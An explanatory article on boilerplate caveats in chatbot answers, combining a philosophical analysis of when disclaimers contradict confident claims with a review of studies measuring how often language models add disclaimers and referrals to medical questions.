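# Boilerplate caveats that contradict a language model's expressed confidence

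## What is a boilerplate caveat?

A boilerplate caveat is a stock warning on a chatbot's answer, such as "I'm not a doctor" or "AI can make mistakes". Its presence and wording depend on the topic or the interface, not on how likely the answer is to be wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often produce such a warning with an answer that sounds like plain fact. The warning suggests that the reader should be cautious, while the answer's tone suggests that it can be trusted. This conflict matters most in medicine, law and finance, where people often cannot check an answer themselves and a wrong one can be harmful.

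Suppose an adult with a headache asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to take, and gets this reply (invented, but ordinary in form):

> I'm not a doctor. The adult dose is 400 mg, up to three times a day, with food. It will probably start working within half an hour. Talk to a pharmacist or your doctor before you take it.
>
> *AI responses may include mistakes.*

| Words in the reply | Label | What they are about | Who writes them |
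|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not a doctor." | Capacity disclaimer | The speaker | The model, sometimes on the company's instruction |
| "The adult dose is 400 mg…" | Confident claim | The medicine | The model |
| "probably" | Claim-level hedge | One claim, the half hour | The model |
| "Talk to a pharmacist…" | Referral | The reader's next step | The model, sometimes on the company's instruction |
| "AI responses may include mistakes." | Interface notice | The product | The company |

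Four of these parts are cautions, and none of them is specific to the dose. The only word that weakens a particular statement is "probably", which applies to how fast the tablet works. The reader will act on the dose, which is stated as firmly as it would be without the cautions.

### The kinds of caution

A company writes an interface notice in advance and shows it alongside every conversation, or every answer of a certain type. The notice in the example copies Google's wording in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, a help page on the AI-written summaries that appear in some search results. OpenAI gives similar warnings about its health feature, which connects medical records to ChatGPT. It acknowledges in its announcement, *Health in ChatGPT*, that the chatbot "can still make mistakes", and adds on the help page that the feature is "not intended for diagnosis or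 treatment". The company also chooses where the notice appears. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, complained in Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that "Google makes people click through before they find any disclaimer". The notice is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. It also repeats what most people already believe. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 and found that 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

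Sometimes a company decides beforehand that its model should add a capacity disclaimer, although the disclaimer looks like a judgement about the question at hand because it is part of the model's own text. Chat products commonly start each conversation with a system prompt, a block of instructions from the company that the user does not normally see. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for one of the Claude models, has a rule that for financial and legal questions Claude should give people the facts they need to decide for themselves, hold back from confident recommendations, and note "that it isn't a lawyer or financial advisor". The same rule appears in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). An older Anthropic prompt had Claude "reminding the person" of the same two facts. The wording has changed a little between versions, but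 the disclaimer is still triggered by the topic of the question.

Outsiders cannot always trace a disclaimer to a rule like this. Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a public record of changes to Claude's system prompts, questioned the model and concluded that Anthropic leaves important portions of the prompts unpublished (*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). If Claude writes "I'm not a doctor", the sentence may come from training or from an unpublished instruction.

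Referrals often accompany capacity disclaimers, but many appear without one. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 41 models on mental health questions, found that 85% of 35,055 answers recommended a professional, while 11% stated that the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations. A company can also write a referral itself, as OpenAI does when it tells users of its health feature to "seek immediate professional help" for urgent symptoms.

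A claim-level hedge is the only caution aimed at a single statement. Researchers often find hedges with word lists. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "perhaps", "might" and "unclear", and has a companion list of boosters, such as "clearly" and "definitely", which signal certainty. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) used a language model to extract the hedges from each sentence, asking for phrases that would fit into "any new sentence about any topic". "Probably" and "I could be mistaken" meet that condition. "I'm not a doctor" doesn't, since it would make little sense after an answer about the capital of Peru.

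Whether a phrase is a boilerplate caveat depends on its position as well as its wording. A model that writes "I could be mistaken" after one date in a biography is hedging that date. When the same phrase ends every answer, it works much like a notice in the interface, except that the model writes it.

The fifth term, boilerplate caveat, sorts cautions by what makes them appear. Any of the other four can be boilerplate, including a hedge.

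### A test for boilerplate

A caveat is boilerplate if the model would still include it when certain of the answer, or would leave it out when guessing. Whether a caveat that isn't boilerplate appears depends on how reliable the answer is.

The interface notice fails the first question because it appears under every answer, including those any competent system would get right. "I'm not a doctor" fails both if the topic triggers it. A model that gave the correct ibuprofen dose a thousand times out of a thousand would still include it, but would omit it when guessing the birth year of an obscure painter. "Probably" is harder to judge. It passes if the model would have dropped it when sure of the half-hour figure, but it is boilerplate if the model puts it into every sentence about how fast a drug works. One reply cannot settle this, because the test depends on what the model would have written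 in other cases. Applying it means collecting many answers on the same topic and checking whether the caveat's presence depends on the model's certainty.

The Opus 5 prompt also contains a caution that comes closer to passing. When a user says that an over-the-counter medicine is for a child, Anthropic has Claude search for the product's label and report the dose for the child's age and weight. If Claude cannot search or cannot find the label, it gives no number "from memory" and refers the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Because the referral depends on whether Claude has found a source, it carries some information about the basis for the reply. Strictly, it still fails the first question, because a model that had memorised the label perfectly would also have to refer the parent. Having a source is a reasonable proxy for reliability, but it does not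 measure the model's certainty.

A caveat can fail the test and still be useful. Someone with chest pain should see a doctor however sure the model is about the cause, and a pharmacist may know what other medicines the person asking about ibuprofen takes. But referring the reader to a pharmacist doesn't help them judge whether 400 mg is the right dose.

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) comes close to sorting caveats by their wording alone. It separates genuine markers of doubt, which tie a claim to some evidence or limit its scope ("some studies suggest"), from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without doing either. Bakhshi compared 225 argumentative texts, a third by human experts, a third by human non-experts and a third by four language models, and found performed hesitancy twice as dense in the models' texts as in the human ones. Some of that excess may come from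 the prompt for the models' essays, which told them to "engage honestly with uncertainty", an instruction the human authors never had. Wording also can't fully settle whether a caveat is boilerplate, because "some studies suggest" counts as genuine even if a model would have written it whatever its confidence in the claim.

### What "confident" means

The test relies on the idea that a model can be certain or can be guessing. That idea needs care because people use "confidence" to mean several different things.

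Expressed confidence, which some papers call decisiveness, is how sure an answer sounds from its wording alone. Counting hedges and boosters captures only part of it. Plain assertions like "The adult dose is 400 mg" contain neither but sound entirely sure, and much of the apparent conflict between caveats and answers comes from such sentences.

Intrinsic confidence is how sure the model is, as shown by its behaviour. Researchers usually estimate it by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often the replies agree. If nineteen of twenty replies give 400 mg, intrinsic confidence in that dose is high. If the replies are split among 200, 400 and 600 mg, it is low, even if each one is worded firmly. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call wording that matches intrinsic confidence *faithful uncertainty*. "I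 am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one.

Accuracy is a separate measure of whether an answer is right or, over many answers, what share are right. A model can give the same wrong dose twenty times out of twenty, in which case its intrinsic confidence is high and its firm wording is faithful, but the reader is still misinformed. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes". Fixing them requires more knowledge, not better wording. The companies also distinguish between sounding sure and being right. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* has the heading "Confidence isn't reliability".

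Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model attaches "90% sure" to a hundred answers and ninety are correct, it is calibrated at that level. Discrimination is how well a signal separates individual right answers from wrong ones.

A model's confidence labels can be well calibrated without helping a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time and writes "60% sure" after every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers carry the same label. Another model might also be right 60% of the time, but write "90% sure" after half of its answers and "30% sure" after the rest. Out of a hundred answers, 45 of the 50 marked 90% are correct, as are 15 of the 50 marked 30%. This model is just as well calibrated and no more accurate overall, but a reader can act on the answers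 marked 90% and look up the others. If it wrote "99%" and "80%" on the same two groups instead, it would be poorly calibrated, but the labels would separate the groups just as well.

Real confidence scores fall between these cases, and even well-calibrated scores can separate correct answers from wrong ones poorly. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with well-calibrated scores and an error rate of 25%. Withholding its least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5% would also mean withholding 52% of its correct answers.

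Ending every reply with "I may be wrong" is like attaching "60% sure" to every answer. The caveat is true of the model in general, and it may even be about as strong as the overall error rate warrants. But because it appears on every reply, it doesn't help someone about to take 400 mg judge whether that particular answer is right.

### How a chat model is made

A chat model acquires its habits of wording in stages. In pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. According to Yona and colleagues, base models seldom express doubt unprompted because they learn from text with an authoritative tone. Developers then fine-tune the model on questions paired with good replies, and it learns to imitate those replies, including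 their stock phrases. In preference training, human raters or a model that imitates them score competing answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind that scores higher. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict the scores so that people don't have to rate each new answer. The system prompt is added last, when the product is in use, and doesn't change the trained network. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's website and mobile apps supply the prompt at the start of every conversation, and updates to it do not apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. The same Claude model can therefore say that it is not a lawyer in the app and omit that sentence in another company's product.

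## When does a caveat really contradict the answer?

It can be reasonable to make a page of confident claims and also warn that some of them may be wrong. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) gives the standard example. An author who has checked every sentence in a book believes each one, yet may admit in the preface that the book contains errors. The sentences and the admission cannot all be true, so the author's beliefs are inconsistent as a set, and the author can see that they are. Yet the author seems reasonable, because readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, which the author had also believed, so this one probably has some too.

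### The arithmetic of many claims

If an answer makes 20 claims, each 98% likely to be true, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.98^20, or about 67%. That leaves about a 33% chance of at least one error. With 35 such claims, an error is more likely than not, and with 100 the chance is about 87%, even though each claim is still 98% likely to be true.

Errors in real answers are often not independent. If all 20 claims come from one source and are right or wrong together, the chance that the answer contains an error stays at 2%. If no two errors ever occur together, that chance reaches 40%, the highest possible figure. A warning about the whole answer is reasonable in every case, but its strength should depend on how likely the claims are to be wrong together.

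Makinson's author also asserts that there are errors, while most chatbot companies warn only that there may be some. For the answer with 20 independent claims, "this contains an error" would be false about two times in three, but "this may contain an error" would be fair. A notice about the product as a whole is safer still, since a chatbot that answers millions of questions will certainly get some wrong.

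### Replies to the paradox

Makinson's own tentative reply is that a set of beliefs can be irrational even if each belief in it is rational. It is reasonable to believe each sentence in the book and to believe the preface, but it doesn't follow that it is reasonable to believe all of them together. He acknowledged the unwelcome result that the author must change some beliefs to make the set rational, though the example doesn't show which ones.

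A common alternative is to treat belief as a matter of degree. Someone can be 98% sure of each claim and 33% sure that the answer contains an error without breaking the rules of probability. The paradox appears only when the author rounds 98% up to "true". This seems the most natural reply for a chatbot's answer, but the reader sees only the rounded version, such as "The adult dose is 400 mg", without a percentage. We still need to explain what a flat statement like that commits its speaker to.

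Another reply keeps all-or-nothing belief but drops the rule that a person who believes each of several claims must also believe them all together. Suppose believing a claim means being at least 95% sure of it. Each of the 20 claims passes this test, but their combination, at 67%, fails. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, concluded that the rule is unreliable in such cases, but partly rehabilitated it as a "lossy" rule. The loss is small for short lists. Two independent claims at 98% are 96% likely to both be true, which still passes the 95% test, but three are only 94% likely to all be true, which fails it.

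Giving up the rule causes a problem, because a lot of reasoning combines claims. Someone who works out a child's dose from the child's weight, the strength of the syrup and the dose per kilogram needs all three figures to be right. In such an answer, a warning about the whole does apply to its conclusion. If a conclusion rests on 20 independent steps, each 98% reliable, the chance that all of them are right is only about 67%. Stating the conclusion as certain would be a mistake, even though each step deserved its firm wording.

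In *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, Jacquette considers a more extreme author, who thinks it highly probable both that everything in the book is true and that the book contains errors. Degrees of belief can't resolve this inconsistency, because the two probabilities must add up to 100% and so can't both be high. Jacquette avoids it by indexing the two claims differently, so that they no longer contradict each other.

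### Where conflict begins

A preface admitting that the book contains an error is harmless only because the book is long. If the book were one sentence, the preface would deny that sentence. The conflict grows gradually as the number of claims falls. Suppose each claim in an answer is 98% likely to be true, independently of the rest, and the reader then learns that at least one is wrong. With 20 claims, the chance that any particular one is wrong rises from 2% to 6%. With four claims it rises to 26%, and with one it rises to 100%.

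A vague closing warning means different things after different answers. Under a two-page biography, "Some of this may be inaccurate" barely changes how believable each date is. If the whole answer is "The adult dose is 400 mg", the same warning can only apply to the dose, so the reader has to take it to mean that the dose may not be 400 mg.

Even that isn't strictly a logical inconsistency. Two statements are inconsistent when they cannot both be true, like "The dose is 400 mg" and "The dose is not 400 mg". "It may not be 400 mg" ordinarily means only that the speaker's evidence doesn't rule out another dose. That can be true even if the dose is 400 mg, although saying both together is clearly defective.

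The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out a similar defect in sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it, and someone else could report the same facts without sounding odd. The absurdity, which philosophers call Moore's paradox, arises only when speakers say it about themselves.

Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, discuss a version about knowledge: "Jane left the party but I don't know that she did." They favour the explanation that a person should assert something outright only if they know it. Someone who says flatly that Jane left therefore presents themselves as knowing it, and the second half of the sentence takes this back. Ordinary conversation offers some support, since "How do you know?" is a natural response to "The plant wilted" but is out of place after "The plant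 wilted, I think", as van Elswyk observes in *Hedging in discourse*. Some other philosophers require only supporting reasons for an assertion, while Vollet, in *Certainty and Assertion*, requires certainty. Whether a language model knows anything is a separate question, but people bring the same habits of interpretation to its sentences.

"It is certainly X, but I may be wrong about X" is worse than the same sentence without "certainly", though how much worse depends on what "certainly" means. Vollet separates subjective certainty, which is a state of mind, from epistemic certainty, which depends on the strength of the person's position. "I feel certain, but I may be wrong" honestly reports a feeling that has misled people before. "It is certainly X" is more naturally read as a claim that the evidence leaves no room for error, and on that reading "I may be wrong" contradicts it.

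### False, or only misleading?

Philosophers have argued most about sentences in which the speaker claims knowledge outright, such as "I know my car is in the car park, but a thief may have taken it." They call these concessive knowledge attributions. Everyone agrees that they typically sound wrong, according to *Confusion about concessive knowledge attributions*. Philosophers disagree about whether such sentences are false or are often true but misleading.

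Stoutenburg, in *Concessive Knowledge Attributions Cannot Be Explained Pragmatically*, defends the simplest explanation, that these sentences sound contradictory because they are. Knowing something would then require ruling out every possibility of error. The worry is that people can hardly ever do this, so they would know very little. David Lewis, who was drawn to the same idea, tried to avoid this conclusion by allowing people to properly ignore some possibilities, depending on the context.

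Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew hold that the sentences are often true. On their view, a person who knows where the car is would normally just say so. A speaker who brings up theft therefore suggests that they have some reason for doubt, and the listener mistakes this suggestion for part of what the sentence means. Stoutenburg replies that speakers can usually cancel a suggestion by disowning it. Someone who says "I don't like Zeke" suggests that they dislike him, but they can explain that they are merely ambivalent. But adding "And I really do know that it is still parked there" to the sentence about the car makes it sound worse, which is a serious problem for Dougherty and Rysiew.

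Jessica Brown defends such caveats by arguing that someone who claims to know something signals that listeners can, for practical purposes, ignore very unlikely errors. On this view, Alice can know that Charlie will be at the theatre on time and still concede that aliens might have abducted him. Stoutenburg doubts that Alice would be treating alien abduction as a genuine possibility. If Alice instead concedes that a bookie may have kidnapped Charlie, and she can't rule out that he gambles, her statement sounds contradictory again.

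Worsnip (2015), in *Possibly False Knowledge*, agrees that the combined sentence is false, but denies that knowledge rules out the possibility of error. Asserting something narrows the possibilities under discussion. After "It's Pretoria", "But it might be Johannesburg" is false within the narrowed range, though the speaker could have said either one truthfully alone. Worsnip compares this to describing a table. A person can truly say that it is flat or that it has little kinks in its surface, but not both together, because mentioning the kinks raises the standard for "flat". The best evidence for this view is that "I think I know the answer: Pretoria. But it might be Johannesburg" sounds fine. If the possibility of error excluded knowledge, the speaker would be claiming to believe they know the answer while admitting that they don't.

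*Epistemic Possibility, Concessive Knowledge Attributions, and Fallibilism* (2023) treats "I know it, but it might be false" as contradictory in every context, rejecting both the appeal to suggestion and Worsnip's appeal to a narrowed range. It classifies "It's so, but maybe it isn't" differently, grouping it with Moore's sentences as a probable breach of the norms of assertion.

That last sentence matters most for chatbots, which usually state a dose without adding that they know it. Worsnip counts the combination as false and the 2023 paper counts it as improper, but on both views the chatbot can fix it by weakening the claim or dropping the caveat. Moving the caveat to the front generally doesn't remove the conflict. Worsnip's exceptions are cases where the speaker learns or works something out between the two statements, as when someone says the caller at the door might be a neighbour,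 opens the door, and announces the pizza delivery. By the same reasoning, a model could write that it is unsure of a dose, look up the label, and then state the dose flatly without conflict.

### What a hedge does to a claim

A hedge weakens a claim, but linguists have used the word for several things. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, introduced it for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", and was interested in categories that have better and worse members. "A penguin is sort of a bird" is true or close to it, while "A robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin is a bird without qualification. Lakoff's list, which was not meant to be complete, includes "roughly" and "strictly speaking" but not "probably" or "I think". These hedges change the claim itself, and the speaker may be entirely sure of the changed claim.

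Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) studied physicians talking to each other and distinguished this blurring of content from weakened commitment. *Hedging*, a survey of the linguistic literature, gives their examples. "His feet were sort of blue" contains an *approximator*, which makes the colour less definite. "I think his feet were blue" contains a *shield*, which leaves the colour as it is but reduces the speaker's commitment to the statement. Similarly, "about 400 mg" is a confident claim about a range, while "400 mg, I think" is a tentative claim about an exact amount. The linguist John Skelton objected that the distinction works only in the abstract. Real sentences do often mix the two, as in "probably about half an hour", but the difference matters to someone measuring out medicine, who needs to know both how precise the figure is and how far to trust it.

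Benton and van Elswyk explain that a speaker who uses a shield, a hedge such as "I believe", conveys that their position is weaker than knowledge. Because the speaker claims less, they take on less responsibility for the truth of the statement. An admission of doubt fits with this weaker position, so "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds normal. "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" sounds odd because the speaker claims knowledge right after hedging.

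Whether a word hedges an answer also depends on the question. "Jane probably left" is a hedged answer to "Who left the party?" but a plain answer to "Who probably left the party?", because the second question is already about probability. A search for hedging words will count both answers as hedged.

Some phrases reduce the speaker's responsibility for a claim without weakening the claim. Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* gives the example of "Don't hold me to this, but…". "I'm not a doctor" seems to work in much the same way. The question "How do you know?" is natural after "I'm not a doctor. The adult dose is 400 mg", but out of place after "It's 400 mg, I think". This suggests that the disclaimer doesn't withdraw the speaker's claim to know the dose. It doesn't contradict that claim either, since people who aren't doctors can know a dose from the packet.

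### Advice that undoes itself

"I can't give medical advice. Take 400 mg" has a different fault, which is that the speaker disclaims giving advice and then gives some. The two sentences can't be logically inconsistent in the way two statements can, because "Take 400 mg" is an instruction and so is neither true nor false. Moore's paradox doesn't quite fit either, because the speaker hasn't expressed doubt about the dose.

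How badly the caveat conflicts with the answer depends on what "can't" means. If it means "am unable to", the next sentence shows that the caveat is false. If it means "am not allowed to" or "am not qualified to", both sentences can be true, but the speaker is doing something they just said they shouldn't do. Either way, the reader has been told to take 400 mg and has learned nothing about whether that amount is right. Van Elswyk makes the related point that when speakers merely take less responsibility for what they say, listeners gain nothing and lose some ability to hold them to account.

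Instructions can also conflict with each other. A reader can't follow both "Take 400 mg now" and "Don't take anything until you have spoken to a pharmacist" unless a pharmacist is already there. "The usual dose is 400 mg. Check with a pharmacist before you take it" is consistent, because the reader can check first and then take the dose.

### Sorting caveats by scope

These cases can be sorted by the caveat's scope. A caveat conflicts with an answer when it covers a particular claim that the answer states without reservation, or an instruction that the answer later gives. When it covers a larger group of claims, the conflict weakens as the group grows.

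| What the caveat covers | Example | Does it conflict with a firm answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker or the product | "I'm not a doctor." | No |
| Many claims together | "Some of these dates may be wrong." | No, unless a firm conclusion depends on all of them |
| One claim | "I may be wrong about the dose." | Yes, unless the claim is worded as tentative too |
| The act of advising | "I can't give medical advice." | Yes, if advice follows |

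A vague caveat such as "I may be wrong" should count as applying to the whole answer. Whether it contradicts the confidence the answer expresses then depends mainly on how many claims the answer makes.

By this rule, the ibuprofen reply doesn't contradict itself. The disclaimer is about the speaker, the notice is about the product, and "probably" is part of the one claim it qualifies. The referral doesn't conflict with the dose either, since the reader can ask the pharmacist and then take the stated dose.

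Small changes in wording would make the caveat contradict the answer. If the notice were "This answer may include mistakes", it would apply to all three of the reply's firm claims: the dose, how often to take it, and the instruction about food. Because there are so few claims, a reader who took the warning seriously would have to doubt the dose. The reply would also contradict itself if it opened with "I can't give medical advice" and then said "Take 400 mg".

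A caveat about the dose itself, such as "I may be wrong about the 400 mg", would contradict the flat statement "The adult dose is 400 mg" unless the model also changed that statement to "I think the adult dose is 400 mg".

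## How often do models add caveats, and to which questions?

Most answers to medical and legal questions include a referral, such as "Talk to a pharmacist or your doctor" in the ibuprofen example. Few include a capacity disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor", which many current models would almost never write. Researchers have called both "disclaimers" and reported rates from about 1% to 99%, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what they counted.

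### The decline of "I'm not a doctor"

For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online and 1,500 medical images (500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions). In early 2025 they sent each question and image three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. The images came with a simple question, such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional, so advice to see a doctor did not count.

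| Models released in | Answers to questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

These averages come from few models. The 2022 figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, as it behaved in 2025, which may differ from what ChatGPT's users saw in 2022. Most of the 2024 average comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers. But rates also declined within each company's models, so the mix of models doesn't explain the decline. OpenAI's rate fell from 26.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% with GPT-4 and zero with GPT-4.5. Google's fell to 2.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Anthropic's fell from 7.3% with Claude 3 Opus to 1.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

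Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* gives the same figures, taken from the version in *npj Digital Medicine*. The 1.05% looks too low, because a simple average of the four 2025 models' rates is about 10%. Three of them added almost no disclaimers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash added them to 26.9% of its answers on mammograms, 68.8% on chest X-rays and 26.0% on skin images. The decline is clearer within a single product, OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose rate on mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero in November.

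The phrase "As an AI language model, I…", which many people still associate with chatbots, was typical of the GPT-3.5 period. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the change with a question from someone who shouted "I resign" at a manager and walked out. GPT-3.5 Turbo began its reply with "I am not a lawyer, but I can offer some general information." In 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro began by assuming that the person lived in California, then immediately explained how the employer would probably treat the outburst.

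### Advice to see a professional

Referrals have not disappeared in the same way. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) used 227 messages that patients wrote to doctors on online consultation sites. Each described undiagnosed symptoms that no doctor had examined in person. A physician and a psychologist rated 77 of the messages as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3) answered every message in July 2025, giving 908 answers.

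Of these answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, either outright or if the symptoms persisted or got worse. The models also gave more urgent advice for more urgent cases. Low-urgency messages made up 34% of the sample but received only 15 of the 213 answers that told the patient to get help urgently. Of the 160 answers to high-urgency messages, 156 told the patient outright to see a professional.

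The models were much less selective about ordinary referrals. Reis defined low-urgency cases as those where online advice was enough at first, yet the published counts imply that at least 57% of answers to these cases told the patient to see a professional without waiting for symptoms to get worse. A patient can therefore infer more about their case from urgent wording than from a plain "see your doctor", which is only slightly informative.

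GPT-4o rated the answers, including its own. On a sample of 240 answers, it agreed moderately well with two doctors, though generally less well than they agreed with each other. The exact split between levels is therefore in some doubt, but there is much less doubt that nearly all the answers contained a referral.

### Why 1% and 97% do not conflict

Sharma and colleagues counted only capacity disclaimers. Reis rated disclaimers and referrals on one five-level scale and recorded only the highest level each answer reached. A sentence that Sharma and colleagues did not count can therefore score near the top of Reis's scale.

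| What the answer includes | Sharma and colleagues | Reis |
|---|---|---|
| No caution of either kind | No disclaimer | Level 1 |
| "I'm not qualified to give medical advice." | Disclaimer | Level 2 |
| "See a doctor if it gets worse." | No disclaimer | Level 3 |
| "Make an appointment with your doctor." | No disclaimer | Level 4 |
| "I'm not qualified to give medical advice. Make an appointment with your doctor." | Disclaimer | Level 4 |
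| "Go to the emergency department now." | No disclaimer | Level 5 |

Grok 3 appears in both studies. It gave no disclaimers when answering the 500 questions, but 89% of its answers to the patients' messages scored at level 4 or 5. These results are compatible if the model regularly refers people to a doctor without saying that it is not a doctor itself. Reis's scale can't show how many answers also contained a capacity disclaimer, because a referral in the same answer hides it.

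A broad definition can raise the count of disclaimers too. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. Its example of a disclaimer includes the sentence "This X-Ray must be reviewed by your child's medical team", which is a referral. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in only 1% to 2% of the answers that late-2024 OpenAI models gave about chest X-rays. The questions also differed, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

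### Models released in 2026

The best recent evidence is *Curbside Chatbots*, the audit of 41 models on mental health questions, because it counted both kinds of caution in the same answers. It found referrals in 85% of answers and capacity disclaimers in 11%, the same split as in the two earlier studies. The referral figure is less certain than the disclaimer figure. Human coders checking the same answers often disagreed about whether one recommended a professional, and they found referrals in 74% of a sample where the automated judge found them in 85%. On disclaimers, the coders agreed 93% of the time.

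Hardly any individual model had a disclaimer rate close to the overall 11%. Twenty-one of the 41 models added a disclaimer to fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus added one to 91%. Five models produced about three fifths of all the disclaimers.

| Model | Recommends a professional | Says it is not a doctor or not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 90.6% | 0.0% |
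| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 79.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 80.7% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 82.0% | 13.8% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 92.3% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 98.0% | 91.0% |

The decline that Sharma and colleagues found did not continue everywhere. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in their test, but the three later Grok models in the audit gave them in 28% to 47% of answers. The two sets of questions differ too much to show that xAI's models changed direction, but capacity disclaimers clearly have not disappeared. There seems to be no comparable count for physical illness that covers models released in 2026.

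### What triggers a caveat

Disclaimer rates vary widely by topic, and riskier topics do not consistently get more disclaimers. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers on mental health, 27.3% on symptoms and treatment, 13.7% on emergencies, 9.6% on test results and 0.3% on drug safety and interactions. The rate was lowest for drug questions even though a wrong answer about a drug interaction can do serious harm. Across all the models, 4.8% of answers about emergencies included a disclaimer, about a third of the rate for symptoms and treatment.

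The topics that trigger a disclaimer also differ between companies. Gemini 1.5 Flash added one to 99% of its answers about test results, while GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to less than 10%.

Caveats may depend more on what the person asks the model to do than on the subject. In *Curbside Chatbots*, asking whether the model would recommend any medication drew a capacity disclaimer 21% of the time, compared with 8% for therapy and 5% for apps. The 0.3% rate on drug safety may be lower because those questions ask for facts, such as whether two drugs interact, whereas recommending a drug is a doctor's job. This is only a possible explanation, since neither study varied the subject and the type of request separately.

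The models also added fewer caveats when the question appeared to come from a clinician. Each case in the audit had three versions, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of their answers to relatives and patients, but in 66% of their answers to clinicians. Capacity disclaimers appeared in 14% of answers to relatives and patients and 6% of answers to clinicians. Part of the difference may come from how the cases were written, since the clinician's version always named the patient's condition and the other versions usually only described the symptoms.

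The models sometimes gave a referral instead of information. Among answers that mentioned lisdexamfetamine, a drug for binge-eating disorder, 70 of 240 to clinicians included a dose, compared with 4 of 265 to patients and relatives. Of those 265 answers, 191 mentioned a prescriber.

Seriousness has a clear effect on referrals, as Reis's urgent cases show, and some effect on disclaimers about images. Sharma and colleagues found more disclaimers on images showing pneumonia, malignant skin conditions or suspicious mammograms than on less worrying images. GPT-4 Turbo included a disclaimer for 52% of the mammograms in the most suspicious category. That rate doesn't show that the model was in doubt, since a highly suspicious mammogram isn't necessarily hard to read.

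In mental health, seriousness made less difference. The models recommended a professional least often for ordinary stress (64% of answers), but more often for social anxiety (93%) than for a first episode of schizophrenia (83%). Rates of capacity disclaimers varied much more between models (0% to 91%) than between conditions (7% to 14%).

The choice of model therefore predicts a capacity disclaimer much better than the patient's condition does. The company is a less reliable predictor than the model. All nine Claude models in the audit had disclaimer rates below 3%, but Alibaba's models ranged from 1.3% to 91% and Google's from 0.4% to 47%. The appendix to *Curbside Chatbots* calls disclosure "a house style rather than a property of the question", though evidently the style can change between releases. Company guidance probably explains some of these changes.

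### Do less accurate models add more disclaimers?

Sharma and colleagues also compared how often each model read the images correctly with how often it added a disclaimer. More accurate models tended to add fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation was strongest for mammograms, at −0.70, and was weaker and not statistically significant for chest X-rays and skin images.

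Each point in this comparison represents a whole model, with one accuracy rate and one disclaimer rate, so the correlation can't show which of a model's answers carried disclaimers or whether those answers were more doubtful than the rest.

More accurate models can add fewer disclaimers, as they did in the study, even if the disclaimers don't help to pick out wrong answers. Suppose an older model gets 50 of 100 answers right and adds disclaimers to 30 at random, while a newer model gets 80 right and adds disclaimers to 10 at random. About 15 of the older model's 30 marked answers will be right, and about 8 of the newer model's 10. In both models, the marked answers are right about as often as the answers overall.

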